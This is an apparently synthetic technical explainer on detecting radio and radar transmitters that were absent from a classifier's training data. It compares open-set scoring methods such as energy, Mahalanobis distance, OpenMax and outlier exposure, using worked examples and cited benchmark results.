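# Recognising inputs from sources absent in training: evidence from radar and radio emitter identification

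## Why a classifier names sources it has never seen

Emitter identification determines which transmitter, or emitter, sent a received radio signal. The emitter may be a radar, a ship's transponder, a drone's control link or a Wi-Fi card. Most recent systems use a neural network. Engineers record signals from a list of sources, a step called enrolment, and train the network to match each recording to its source. Spectrum monitors use these systems to trace interference and unlicensed transmissions, and services that monitor ships and aircraft use them to identify what they detect. A network of cheap wireless devices can also use one to decide which devices to admit, in which case a misidentification can let in an unauthorised device.

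All of this applies only if the transmitter was in the training data. New transmitters keep appearing, and an ordinary classifier labels each of them as one it was trained on.

### The forced choice

A table of radar parameters in *WVEmbs with its Masking* (2025), a paper on sorting radar pulses, provides an example. The first ten radars in it send pulses 8 to 11 microseconds long, at frequencies between 9,557 and 9,643 megahertz. The eleventh sends pulses of only 1 to 2 microseconds but otherwise resembles the first ten. Its frequencies overlap with theirs, its pulses follow one another at nearly the same intervals as radar 8's, and they arrive from the same range of directions as radar 3's.

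If an engineer trains a classifier on ten radars and an eleventh then switches on, the classifier will label the new signal with one of the ten names. It may well do so with high confidence, for example "radar 8, 98%".

The reason lies in the last step of the calculation. The network produces one raw score $z_k$ for each of the $K$ sources in its training data, and a function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities:

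$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}}$$

The system then reports the source with the largest $p_k$. With ten radars, there are ten probabilities that always add up to one, so no probability is left for "none of these".

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they don't reflect whether the scores are high or low overall. If radar 8 has a raw score of 6 and the other nine have 0, softmax gives radar 8 a probability of 0.978. Subtracting 4 from every score leaves radar 8 with 2 and the rest with −4, but the probability is still 0.978. If uniformly low scores were a sign that the signal fits nothing on the list, that information is lost. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, describe softmax confidence as a relative score. It measures which known class explains the input best, but not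 whether any of them explains it well enough.

A classifier can identify known sources accurately and still fail to detect unknown ones. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports a classifier that named known signal types with 94.5% accuracy on average when the signal was stronger than the noise. Its accuracy at detecting unknown types was 0%, "by design". Scholl (2025), in *Identification of Radar Signals from the Spectrogram with Open-Set Deep Learning*, reached 97% accuracy on 50 radar emitters but still needed separate techniques to detect emitters absent from the training data.

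### How confident the wrong name is

A classifier that must choose among known sources will always misname an unknown one, but not necessarily with high confidence. If a classifier trained on ten sources always gave each a probability of about 0.1 when the signal came from an unknown source, an engineer could reject any signal whose top probability was low.

Radio researchers disagree about how far to trust a classifier's probabilities to reveal an unknown device. *HyDRA* (2025), on recognising individual devices, assumes that these probabilities are generally lower and more evenly spread when the device is unknown. *C2T-OpenMax* (2026), on Wi-Fi devices, warns that the top probability can stay too high on unknown samples.

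*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) partly supports the warning with a theorem about ReLU networks, a very common kind whose basic unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where each raw score changes along a straight line with its own slope. The gap between the score with the largest slope and the others then grows without limit, and softmax turns that gap into a probability approaching one. The proof requires that no two classes have the same linear part in a region, a condition that trained networks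 hardly ever break.

The proof also applies only to inputs that can grow without bound. Images can't, as Hein and colleagues point out, and radio engineers usually scale each signal to a standard power before classifying it. The result doesn't hold for all networks either. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably built extra class removes the effect. Moreover, a new radar is seldom a far-away input. The eleventh radar above is very close to the other ten on most measurements.

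Some of the clearest experimental evidence on such near neighbours comes from photographs. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on 50 aircraft variants and tested them with 50 others. Of the unknown aircraft that drew a confidence of at least 0.9, the system accepted 48% under a known name when it used an older image network and 87% when it used a much stronger one. This share rose even though the stronger network also increased the share of known aircraft accepted and named correctly, from 10% to 50%. The comparison used default thresholds and did not equalise the rate at which the two systems rejected known aircraft, so part of the rise may reflect a more lenient cut-off. Still, better features clearly did not eliminate the problem. Aircraft variants are also a fair stand-in for transmitters, since both differ from their neighbours only in small details.

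### Four tasks on one packet

In *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test network with ten enrolled devices and five rogue ones, all using LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard for sensors and similar equipment. A rogue device in this network might send one packet (a short burst of data).

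A closed-set classifier assigns every packet to one of the ten enrolled devices. A rogue device therefore receives the identity of the enrolled device it most resembles, and that identity gives it access.

In open-set recognition, the system must still name the ten enrolled devices correctly, but it must return "unknown" for any other device. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on image recognition, gives the usual rule. The system computes a score $S(x)$ for the input $x$ alongside the class probabilities. If $S(x) \ge \theta$, where $\theta$ is a threshold, it returns the most probable known class; otherwise it returns "unknown". Here a high score means that the input is familiar. Many systems instead use an unfamiliarity score and reverse the inequality.

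In anomaly detection, as *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues, 2025) defines it for radio, the system decides only whether the packet is legitimate or rogue. It doesn't identify which of the ten devices sent a legitimate packet.

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that differ from the training data. Taken literally, that covers both a packet from a rogue device and a packet from an enrolled device with a damaged antenna. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that most researchers look only for new classes, which makes the task generally interchangeable with open-set recognition in classification. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) finds that the boundary between the two has effectively disappeared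 in recent image work. The literal sense is worth keeping for radio, because a damaged antenna and a rogue device call for opposite responses.

### What a receiver records

A radio receiver samples the incoming wave many times a second and stores two numbers each time, the in-phase (I) and quadrature (Q) components. Together they give the wave's strength and its phase, which is how far the wave is through its cycle. Many classifiers take the I/Q samples directly, while others take a spectrogram, a picture of how the signal's energy is spread across frequencies over time.

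Many radars transmit in short pulses and listen for echoes in between. A receiver that intercepts these pulses can reduce each one to a few measurements. *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings* (Gunn et al., 2026) lists the standard ones as time of arrival, frequency, pulse width, angle of arrival and amplitude. Engineers call this record a pulse description word. The gaps between arrival times give the pulse repetition interval. Since pulses from several radars arrive mixed together, software first has to sort them into one train per radar.

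These measurements describe what a radar does by design, and two radars of the same model can be set to do the same thing. Telling them apart requires a fingerprint, the small flaws that manufacturing leaves in the hardware. Zhang and colleagues list the main ones: the oscillator runs slightly off its nominal frequency; the mixer, which shifts the signal up to its transmission frequency, processes I and Q slightly unequally; and the power amplifier distorts strong signals. These flaws don't disturb communication, because receivers compensate for them.

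*Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (Krasnov, Milosheski and colleagues, 2025) describes the transmitted signal as the message plus a far smaller device-specific remainder, the fingerprint. If every device sends the same message, as in the fixed preamble that opens a packet, the fingerprint distinguishes one device from another. If the messages differ, the much larger differences between them obscure the fingerprint.

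### A new source or new conditions

The flaws of the transmitter are only part of what arrives. Zhang and colleagues model the received signal as

$$y = R\,[\,h * F_k(x)\,] + n$$

Here $y$ is what the receiver records, $x$ is the intended signal and $F_k$ is the effect of transmitter $k$'s hardware. The term $h$ describes the path through the air, including reflections from walls and ground, and the asterisk is the operation that applies it to the signal. $R$ is the effect of the receiver's imperfect hardware, and $n$ is noise.

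A new source means a new $k$, and the right answer is "unknown". Researchers call this change in the set of classes semantic shift. If a known device moves to another room, or a technician replaces the receiver, $k$ stays the same while $h$ or $R$ changes. This is covariate shift, a change in the inputs only, and the system should still name the device correctly. In some cautious applications, it is better to reject both. However, the classifier receives only $y$, and nothing in that signal marks what comes from the transmitter and what comes from the room.

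Heat makes the distinction even less clear, because it changes $F_k$ itself while the device stays the same. Zhang and colleagues describe a seven-month study in which a device's frequency offset changed quickly as the device warmed up after being switched on, though its average stayed fairly stable over the months. In *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) recorded radar pulses from 12 transmitters so that others could study such changes. They ran one session, repeated it the next day without changing anything, and ran a third after warming the transmitters on a 70 °C hot plate.

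### Waveform, model or individual

Whether a source counts as new also depends on what the labels name. Some systems recognise only the waveform type, the pattern a transmitter imposes on its signal. In *RadarML*, White, Hosford and Ritchie (2026) published about two million recorded radar waveforms for that purpose. Other systems recognise the make or model. In *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sort drones into 25 types from their radio signals. The finest task is specific emitter identification, also called radio-frequency fingerprinting, which tells apart individual devices even of the same model. In *Semi-Global Attention … Open-Set Radar Emitter Individual Identification*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) work at that level with three radars and note that most algorithms for the task still assume a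 closed list.

A second drone of an enrolled type counts as known for a type classifier but unknown for a fingerprinting system. If an enrolled radar switches to a new waveform, a waveform classifier should reject the signal, but a fingerprinting system should still identify the radar. A success rate on one of these tasks is therefore a poor guide to performance on another.

Individual transmitters are a particularly good test case for the failure to recognise sources absent from training, because an experimenter can check which device was transmitting. The experimenter can also leave some devices out of the training data, have every device send the same signal, and repeat the test the next day. Using similar devices makes the task harder. The 12 BladeSEI transmitters came from a single batch, which keeps the differences between them small, and a neural network still told them apart almost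 perfectly when the signal was strong. That test used one receiver channel and one session, and the network did little better than guessing at the weakest signal level.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a test contains 100 signals from known sources and 100 from unknown ones. The system gives each signal an unfamiliarity score and rejects those above a threshold, with these results:

| | Rejected as unknown | Accepted under a known name |
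|---|---|---|
| 100 signals from unknown sources | 70 | 30 |
| 100 signals from known sources | 10 | 90 |

The system rejected 70% of the unknown signals, which is its detection rate, and accepted the other 30%, which is its miss rate. It also rejected 10% of the known signals by mistake, which is its false-alarm rate. Some of the 90 known signals it accepted may have been assigned to the wrong known source. These rates don't count such errors, but closed-set accuracy does, because it is the share of signals named correctly when all of them come from known sources.

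A lower threshold catches more unknown signals but raises more false alarms. To compare systems without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random unknown signal scores higher than a random known one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test above allows 10,000 such pairs. In 6,300 of them, the unknown signal is above the threshold and the known one is below it, so the order is right. In 300, the order is wrong. In the remaining 3,400, both signals are on the same side of the threshold and the table doesn't show which scored higher, so the AUROC could lie anywhere between 0.63 and 0.97. An AUROC alone also doesn't determine the miss rate at any particular threshold.

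The LoRa test shows that a system can name enrolled devices accurately without detecting rogues reliably. With moderately strong signals, Ma and colleagues report 91.1% accuracy in naming enrolled devices and an AUROC of just over 0.72 for detecting rogues. This AUROC means that if one rogue packet and one genuine packet are picked at random, the rogue looks more familiar about 28% of the time.

Papers differ in which inputs they count as positive, so a published false positive rate can refer to either of two opposite errors. Yang and colleagues count normal inputs as positive, so a false positive is an unknown input that the system accepted. Krasnov and colleagues code unknown emitters as 1 and known ones as 0, which makes a false positive a known emitter flagged as unknown. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals*, withheld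 three of eleven waveform types from training and tested a classifier that rejects inputs on low softmax confidence. The classifier named the known types with 98% accuracy and had a false positive rate of 92%. That paper counts known signals as positive, so a threshold that kept 95% of known signals also accepted 92% of unknown ones.

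## Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

The most obvious way to detect an unknown source is to check for a low top softmax probability, but this can miss many unknown signals, as the earlier test on withheld waveform types shows. Most alternatives use quantities that the classifier computes before it produces that probability.

A typical network first turns the signal into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called features and written $\phi$ below. A final linear layer combines the features into raw scores $z_k$, called logits, which softmax turns into probabilities. An unfamiliarity score can start from the probabilities, the logits, the features or the signal itself. A post-hoc score works with a trained classifier without retraining it. In the formulas here, higher values mean less familiar inputs unless noted otherwise.

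### Probabilities and logits

Hendrycks and Gimpel made the maximum softmax probability the standard baseline in 2017. As an unfamiliarity score it is

$$u_{\text{softmax}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

Suppose a classifier for three sources produces the logits (9, 2, 1) for one signal and (4, −3, −4) for another. The gaps between the logits are the same, so the top probability is about 0.999 both times. Yet every logit of the second signal is five lower. The energy score, which researchers adopted from about 2020, keeps that information:

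$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

The constant $T$ is usually 1. The logarithm of the sum, called the log-sum-exp, is about 9.0 for the first signal and 4.0 for the second. Their energies are therefore −9.0 and −4.0, and a threshold of −6 would reject only the second.

An even simpler score is the negative of the largest logit, here −9 and −4. The log-sum-exp lies between the largest logit and that logit plus $\log K$, and the two scores differ noticeably only when several sources have logits close to the largest. For example, logits of (4, 4, 4) have a log-sum-exp of 5.1.

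An unknown source may produce low logits because its feature vector is short. Apart from a constant, the logit for each known source is the length of the input's feature vector times the length of that source's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, cite earlier findings that images from unknown classes tend to have shorter feature vectors, which lowers all the logits. However, Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, describe a competing method whose designers found longer vectors for unknown images on large datasets.

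The energy score's results are correspondingly uneven. On brain recordings of epileptic seizures, *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.642 for energy and 0.551 for softmax. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) tests energy on photographs with several networks. Energy reached an AUROC of 0.90 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 0.84 on the much larger ImageNet with an older network, ResNet-50. With newer networks on ImageNet, it fell to between 0.59 and 0.77, even though newer networks generally classify better. An engineer who switches to a better classifier therefore can't assume that the old score will still work. ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing the energy, raised the lowest ImageNet figure from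 0.59 to 0.81.

### Distances between features

Another approach compares the new signal's features with those of the training signals. The nearest-neighbour score adds up the distances to the $k$ closest ones:

$$D(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert \phi - \phi_{(i)} \rVert$$

Here $\phi_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th nearest training feature vector. Some versions use only the distance to the $k$-th neighbour. The score requires no assumption about the shape of each source's cluster.

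The Mahalanobis distance does require one. It summarises each source by its mean feature vector $\mu_c$ and describes the spread around all the means with one shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$M(x) = \min_c\; (\phi - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (\phi - \mu_c)$$

The matrix gives more weight to distance in directions where known signals vary little. Suppose a source's features have a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 0.5 along the other. A signal 3 units from the mean scores 1 along the first axis and 36 along the second. This works well if the clusters are ellipses of similar shape, but badly if one source forms two separate clumps, for example because its radar has two operating modes.

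Nearest neighbours also do better in some settings than others. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared five post-hoc detectors on unknown classes that resembled the known ones. Nearest neighbours came first on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.906, and last on ImageNet, with 0.711. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that nearest neighbours did better than a variant of the Mahalanobis distance on ships' transponders.

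### OpenMax

OpenMax (Bendale and Boult, 2016) was the first well-known open-set method for deep networks. It also measures an input's distance from a source's mean, but compares that distance with how far the source's most unusual signals lie from the mean. *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applied OpenMax to radio transmitters of the same type.

The engineer first collects the features of all correctly classified training signals and averages them for each source. The next step is to compute every signal's distance from its source's mean. Wang and colleagues add a weighted straight-line distance to one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The engineer then keeps only the largest distances for each source and fits a Weibull distribution to them:

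$$F_k(d) = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{d-\tau_k}{\lambda_k}\right)^{\kappa_k}\right], \quad d > \tau_k$$

The three constants set the curve's starting point, width and shape. The choice of a Weibull comes from extreme value theory. If the distribution of the largest of many independent measurements converges after rescaling, its limit must belong to one of three families, and the Weibull is the one for bounded quantities.

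When a new signal arrives, the system computes its distance $d_k$ from the mean of each of the few highest-scoring sources. It then moves a share $r_k$ of each of their logits to a new "unknown" logit:

$$\hat z_k = z_k(1-r_k), \qquad \hat z_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_k r_k z_k$$

For the top source, $r_k$ equals $F_k(d_k)$. For the next sources in the ranking, it is only a fraction of $F_k(d_k)$, and for the rest it is zero. Softmax then runs over all $K+1$ logits.

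This example uses the logits (9, 2, 1) again and adjusts only the top source. If the signal lies far out in that source's tail, with $F = 0.9$, the top logit drops to 0.9 and the unknown logit becomes 8.1, which gives "unknown" a probability of 0.996. If $F = 0.3$, the two logits are 6.3 and 2.7, and the top source has a probability of 0.96.

The elaborate statistics have no obvious advantage. In *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025), two OpenMax classifiers identified known plankton with 97% accuracy but rejected only 70% and 72% of the unknown ones. Other methods in the same table rejected 69% to 74%, and the results varied by about 7 to 13 percentage points between runs.

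On ImageNet, van den Bergh and colleagues got better results from two newer related methods that use the length of the feature vector. PostMax divides the largest logit by that length plus one, then fits an extreme-value distribution to the result. GHOST measures how many standard deviations each feature lies from the predicted class's mean, adds these up and divides the largest logit by the total. In both methods, a high value means the input is familiar. The version of OpenMax in that comparison used only the angle between vectors, so it ignored length.

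### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a signal and then tries to rebuild it. If it has trained only on known sources, it should in theory rebuild their signals well and others badly. The score is the mean squared difference between the signal $x$ and its rebuilt version $\hat x$ over all $N$ recorded values:

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(x_n - \hat x_n)^2$$

*Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.467, slightly worse than chance, for autoencoder reconstruction error on mobile base stations. This is probably because the fingerprint is a tiny part of the signal. The error mostly measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the message and the noise, so an unknown transmitter can produce a lower error than a known one if it sends the same kind of message over a cleaner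 path. Reconstruction error might work better on a radar with an entirely new waveform.

### Reciprocal points

The methods so far leave the classifier as it is. Training with reciprocal points, which Chen and others introduced in 2020, changes how it learns. An ordinary classifier learns what each source looks like. This one learns, for each source $c$, a point $p_c$ in feature space that stands for everything *except* that source. A signal's logit for the source rises as its features move away from that point:

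$$z_c = \frac{1}{D}\lVert \phi - p_c \rVert^2 - \phi^{\top} p_c$$

$D$ is the number of features. The network trains on these logits with the usual cross-entropy loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct source. A further penalty applies when a training signal strays too far from its own source's reciprocal point:

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{D}\lVert \phi - p_c\rVert^2 - \rho\right)$$

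The network also learns the limit $\rho$. Known sources are meant to spread out towards the edge of a bounded region, leaving unknown ones in the middle, where no logit is high. The unfamiliarity score is the negative of the largest logit.

Reciprocal points once had a clear lead on image benchmarks, but Vaze and colleagues found that most of it came from better training settings. They trained an ordinary classifier with similar care and scored inputs by its largest logit. Averaged over six benchmarks, its AUROC differed by only 0.03 percentage points from that of an enhanced version of reciprocal points. The ordinary classifier scored four to five points higher on bird species, while reciprocal points scored about one point higher on ImageNet. Van den Bergh and colleagues also found only negligible gains from reciprocal points on small image sets, and their attempt to combine the method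 with a newer type of network was unstable. Abdul Razak and colleagues tried alternative training objectives on ships, and none outperformed plain cross-entropy.

### An unknown that looks typical

Sometimes a new transmitter lands in the middle of a known one's cluster. Consider a classifier with two features and three known sources, A, B and C:

$$z_A = 2\phi_1 + \phi_2, \qquad z_B = 2\phi_2, \qquad z_C = \phi_1 - 3\phi_2$$

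Signals from A cluster around the point (4, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each direction. At the centre of the cluster the logits are (9, 2, 1), as in the earlier example. An unknown transmitter then sends a signal with features (4.1, 0.9). Its logits are (9.1, 1.8, 1.4), so its top softmax probability is again 0.999 and its log-sum-exp is 9.1. By energy, it looks slightly more familiar than a signal at the centre of A's cluster.

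Distances don't reveal the newcomer either. Its signal's squared Mahalanobis distance from A's centre is 0.22, and if the cluster is Gaussian, about nine in ten of A's own signals lie farther out. The signal is surrounded by A's training signals, so its nearest neighbours are close, and it is far from the tail that OpenMax models. Reciprocal points would also fail if they produced the same overlap, because their score depends only on the features. An autoencoder works from the signal itself, but it misses the newcomer if it reconstructs that signal as accurately as it reconstructs A's.

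No threshold or better formula can fix this because, as van den Bergh and colleagues put it, post-processing can't undo damage to the features. The system has to measure a different property of the signal.

Cai, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Open Set RF Fingerprinting Identification*, scored how unfamiliar a signal was using 30 legitimate and 15 rogue LoRa devices. Their classifier first identifies the most likely device. A second network then compares the signal's spectrogram with the average spectrogram of that device alone, which also keeps overlap with other legitimate devices from affecting the decision. This gave an AUROC of 0.979, which fell to 0.914 when the second network received the classifier's features instead of spectrograms. Those features had apparently lost details that weren't needed to tell the 30 legitimate devices apart but would have exposed the rogues. All the recordings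 came from one fixed indoor position, so little other than the device could make the spectrograms vary.

### Training on outliers

Developers can also show the network some examples of what it should reject. These might be recordings from spare transmitters that will never appear on the list of known sources. In outlier exposure, the network learns to spread its probabilities evenly over the $K$ known sources whenever it receives such a recording:

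$$L = L_{\text{known}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second, which is smallest when every $p_k$ equals $1/K$. A related method, Objectosphere, pushes the feature vectors of outliers towards zero length. The simplest option is to add one more output for "none of these" and train it like any other class.

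All three assume that future unknowns will resemble the outliers in training more than they resemble the known sources. Van den Bergh and colleagues show that the outliers' resemblance to the known sources also matters. With a few easily distinguished image classes, training on outliers improved a combined measure of naming and rejection by up to 5.9 percentage points. On the harder ImageNet tests, where the outliers looked much like the known classes, outlier exposure and Objectosphere mostly did worse than ordinary training.

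Feature length explains the reversal. A network can easily equalise its logits by shrinking the feature vector, since a zero-length vector makes them all equal. If an outlier looks like a known class, the feature vectors of that class shrink too. Van den Bergh and colleagues reproduced this with handwritten digits as known classes and handwritten letters as outliers. A handwritten "l" is hard to tell from a 1. Under the two shrinking methods, the share of 1s that the system accepted and named correctly fell to between 58% and 89%, depending on the score, while the share for digits without a lookalike letter stayed above 96%.

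The extra output avoided this problem, because the network must still produce long feature vectors to assign outliers to their own class with confidence. Combined with PostMax, it brought gains of up to 8.3 points on the hardest ImageNet test. This is relevant to radio fingerprinting, where a spare transmitter of the same model is about as similar to a known source as an outlier can be. The tests covered only images, but they make the extra output the safer first choice.

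Developers without spare transmitters can generate outliers artificially. Karunaratne, Hanna and Cabric (2021), in *Open Set RF Fingerprinting using Generative Outlier Augmentation*, worked with 71 Wi-Fi transmitters. They used an autoencoder to compress signals from authorised devices into points, drew the smallest ellipsoid that enclosed them, and picked random positions in a thin shell around it. The autoencoder's decoder turned 7,500 of these positions into artificial signals, and the classifier trained on them as outliers. When only a few devices were authorised, accuracy on a test with 30 unknown transmitters rose by more than 15%. However, the result depended on the shell's thickness, and they picked the best value using test results that a real operator wouldn't have.

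Karunaratne and colleagues' method works if unknown devices lie just outside the ellipsoid that known devices occupy. It generates no signals inside the ellipsoid, so it provides no training examples of an unknown device that falls between two known ones. Generating more signals doesn't fill these gaps, and the researchers saw almost no further improvement beyond a certain number.

For drones, Gao and colleagues trained a generator to imitate unknown types and kept the artificial signals that their classifier got wrong. They then retrained only the classifier's last layer and applied a version of OpenMax, reaching 95.1% accuracy on the closed-set test and 96.1% on the open-set test. Retraining one layer takes little compute but leaves the features unchanged, so the classifier still can't separate a real drone of an unknown type from a known drone with the same features.

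### A comparison on radio fingerprints

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi applied several detectors from image research to radio signals. Their data came from four 4G base stations in Salt Lake City, recorded by one fixed receiver on two days. They cut the recordings into pieces of 512 I/Q samples and scaled each piece to the same energy. They trained a small ResNet to recognise three of the stations, with each station on each day as a separate class, making six known classes. The fourth station, called "bes", served as the unknown transmitter.

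The three main detectors transform each feature separately and then compute the energy. ReAct replaces each feature $\phi_j$ with $\min(\phi_j, b)$, so it has one setting, the cap $b$. VRA also sets small features to zero and shifts the middle range by a constant, so it has three settings. PLF uses a function made of three straight-line pieces, with seven settings.

Developers usually choose those settings using examples of unknown inputs. Mondal and colleagues proposed simulated hold-out tuning, which doesn't need such examples. The developer removes a few randomly chosen known classes from the training data, trains a fresh copy of the network on the rest, and treats the removed classes as unknown. The developer repeats this with other random choices, then uses a search program to look for the settings with the best average AUROC across all the copies. The final detector uses these settings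 with the original network, which was trained on every known class. For the base stations, this meant removing two of the six classes at a time and training six extra networks.

The table below gives AUROCs. For "real unknowns", Mondal and Sundaramoorthi tuned the detector on recordings of the bes station from the other recording day. For "hold-out", they tuned it without any bes recordings.

| Detector | bes on day 1, real unknowns | bes on day 1, hold-out | bes on day 2, real unknowns | bes on day 2, hold-out |
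|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.876 | 0.931 | 0.534 | 0.497 |
| VRA | 0.866 | 0.950 | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| PLF | 0.450 | 0.932 | 0.757 | 0.758 |

Hold-out tuning did better than real examples on day 1 and about as well on day 2. PLF scored 0.450, worse than chance, when its seven settings were tuned on real recordings of the right transmitter but from the wrong day. Tuning on real examples can produce a poor detector if they cover too little of what the system will encounter.

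The day mattered more than the detector in most of these comparisons. With hold-out tuning, VRA detected the bes station very well on day 1 and much less well on day 2, although the transmitter was the same. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi suggest that the station's day-2 features overlapped more with those of the known stations. That would also explain why tuning on real examples barely helped.

For both days together, hold-out tuning gave 0.858 for ReAct, 0.907 for VRA and 0.902 for PLF. Tuning on 30% of the real unknown data gave 0.874 for ReAct and 0.935 for PLF, so tuning without that data lowered the results by only two or three hundredths. However, the combined figures overstate how well the detectors work, because day 1, the easier day, counts five times as much as day 2. The dataset has about 51,755 pieces per station from day 1 and only 10,351 from day 2. If both days counted equally,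 the hold-out results would be about 0.71 for ReAct, 0.82 for VRA and 0.85 for PLF.

The evidence is also limited because the test had only one unknown transmitter. Each station stood in a different place, so the detectors may have picked up the signal's path through the city as much as the hardware. The random hold-outs remove two of the six classes, but only three of the 15 possible pairs make up a whole station. The other 12 leave each removed station in the training data on its other day, which teaches the detector to treat a change of day as a new source.

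The evidence for hold-out tuning is broader on images. Mondal and colleagues compared it with tuning on random noise and on slightly altered known images. On the two CIFAR datasets, hold-out tuning gave the best AUROC in 10 of 12 tests for both VRA and PLF. Results were more mixed for detectors with one setting, such as ReAct and nearest neighbours, which makes sense because one setting leaves little room for a bad fit. Hold-out tuning sometimes did better than tuning on outliers chosen for the benchmark, and sometimes did worse by about three points.

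### Is a good classifier enough?

Vaze and colleagues argue that much of this complexity may be unnecessary. In their view, a classifier that is more accurate on known classes is also better at detecting unknown ones, so developers could mostly work on improving that accuracy and use the largest logit as the score.

Across three training methods tested on standard image benchmarks, closed-set accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. Part of that may reflect differences between the datasets, since handwritten digits are easier than varied photographs on both measures. But the relationship also held among different networks on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.88 for unknown classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for those that didn't. The correlation was almost perfect within the ResNet family.

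Their best evidence is the effect of changing the training. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, the published baseline had an AUROC of 0.577. Longer training, more varied training images and similar improvements raised it to 0.827 without any open-set technique. Switching the score from softmax to the largest logit then added only 0.003.

Vaze and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a classifier's probabilities match actual frequencies, so a more accurate classifier should also be better calibrated, meaning that it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. It should then be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. This last step is weak because calibration is measured on inputs from known classes, and a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on those and still be certain about everything else.

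Later results support a weaker version of the claim. A poor classifier limits detection. The seizure classifier that produced the AUROC of 0.642 classified known types correctly only 55% to 74% of the time. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee good detection, as the plankton classifiers show. Accuracy also becomes uninformative near 100%. In *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026), two systems recognised known cattle with 99.5% and 99.9% accuracy. With thresholds that accepted only one unknown animal in a thousand, they correctly identified 93.6% and 96.1% of the known ones.

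Better detection of unfamiliar inputs can even come with lower accuracy on familiar ones. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a system that detected new kinds of attack much better than its rivals, including OpenMax, but was less accurate on known traffic. For radio fingerprints, improving the classifier is still a sensible first step, as long as the developer measures detection separately.

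### Limited data, computing time or labels

An engineer who receives a finished classifier without its training data can score inputs using softmax, the largest logit or the energy. All three take almost no computing time. If the supplier reveals only probabilities, softmax is the only choice. If the logits are available, energy and the largest logit are usually better, though the engineer should check that this still holds whenever the network changes.

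Nearest-neighbour scoring requires recordings from known sources, but they don't have to be labelled. Its main drawback is the storage and searching involved. With 512 features per signal at four bytes each, 50,000 training signals take up about 100 megabytes, and a simple search compares each new signal with all of them. A server can handle this easily, but it may be too much for a small sensor.

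The Mahalanobis distance suits the sensor better, because the means of ten sources and one covariance matrix fit in about a megabyte. It needs labels and enough data to estimate the matrix. With 512 features and only 300 recordings, the matrix has no inverse, so the formula fails unless the engineer simplifies the matrix. OpenMax also needs labels, as well as many recordings of each source. If a source has 50 recordings and the engineer fits the curve to the 20 most distant, the supposed extremes make up 40% of that source's recordings.

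Reconstruction error needs no labels but requires a second network, and the base-station result gives little reason to build one for fingerprinting. Reciprocal points require labels and a full training run, so they are worth trying mainly when the developer already plans to train a classifier.

Hold-out tuning needs labels and several extra training runs. Mondal and colleagues trained 50 extra networks for CIFAR-10 alone, and they warn that this much training could be prohibitive for large language models. A developer who can't do this can choose a score with few or no settings to tune. A developer with a few spare transmitters can also record them and train the network once with an added "none of these" output.

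## Testing with sources held out of training

None of these scores is guaranteed to detect a new transmitter, so an engineer has to measure how often the chosen score misses one. The usual way is to leave some transmitters out of training and then test the finished system on their signals.

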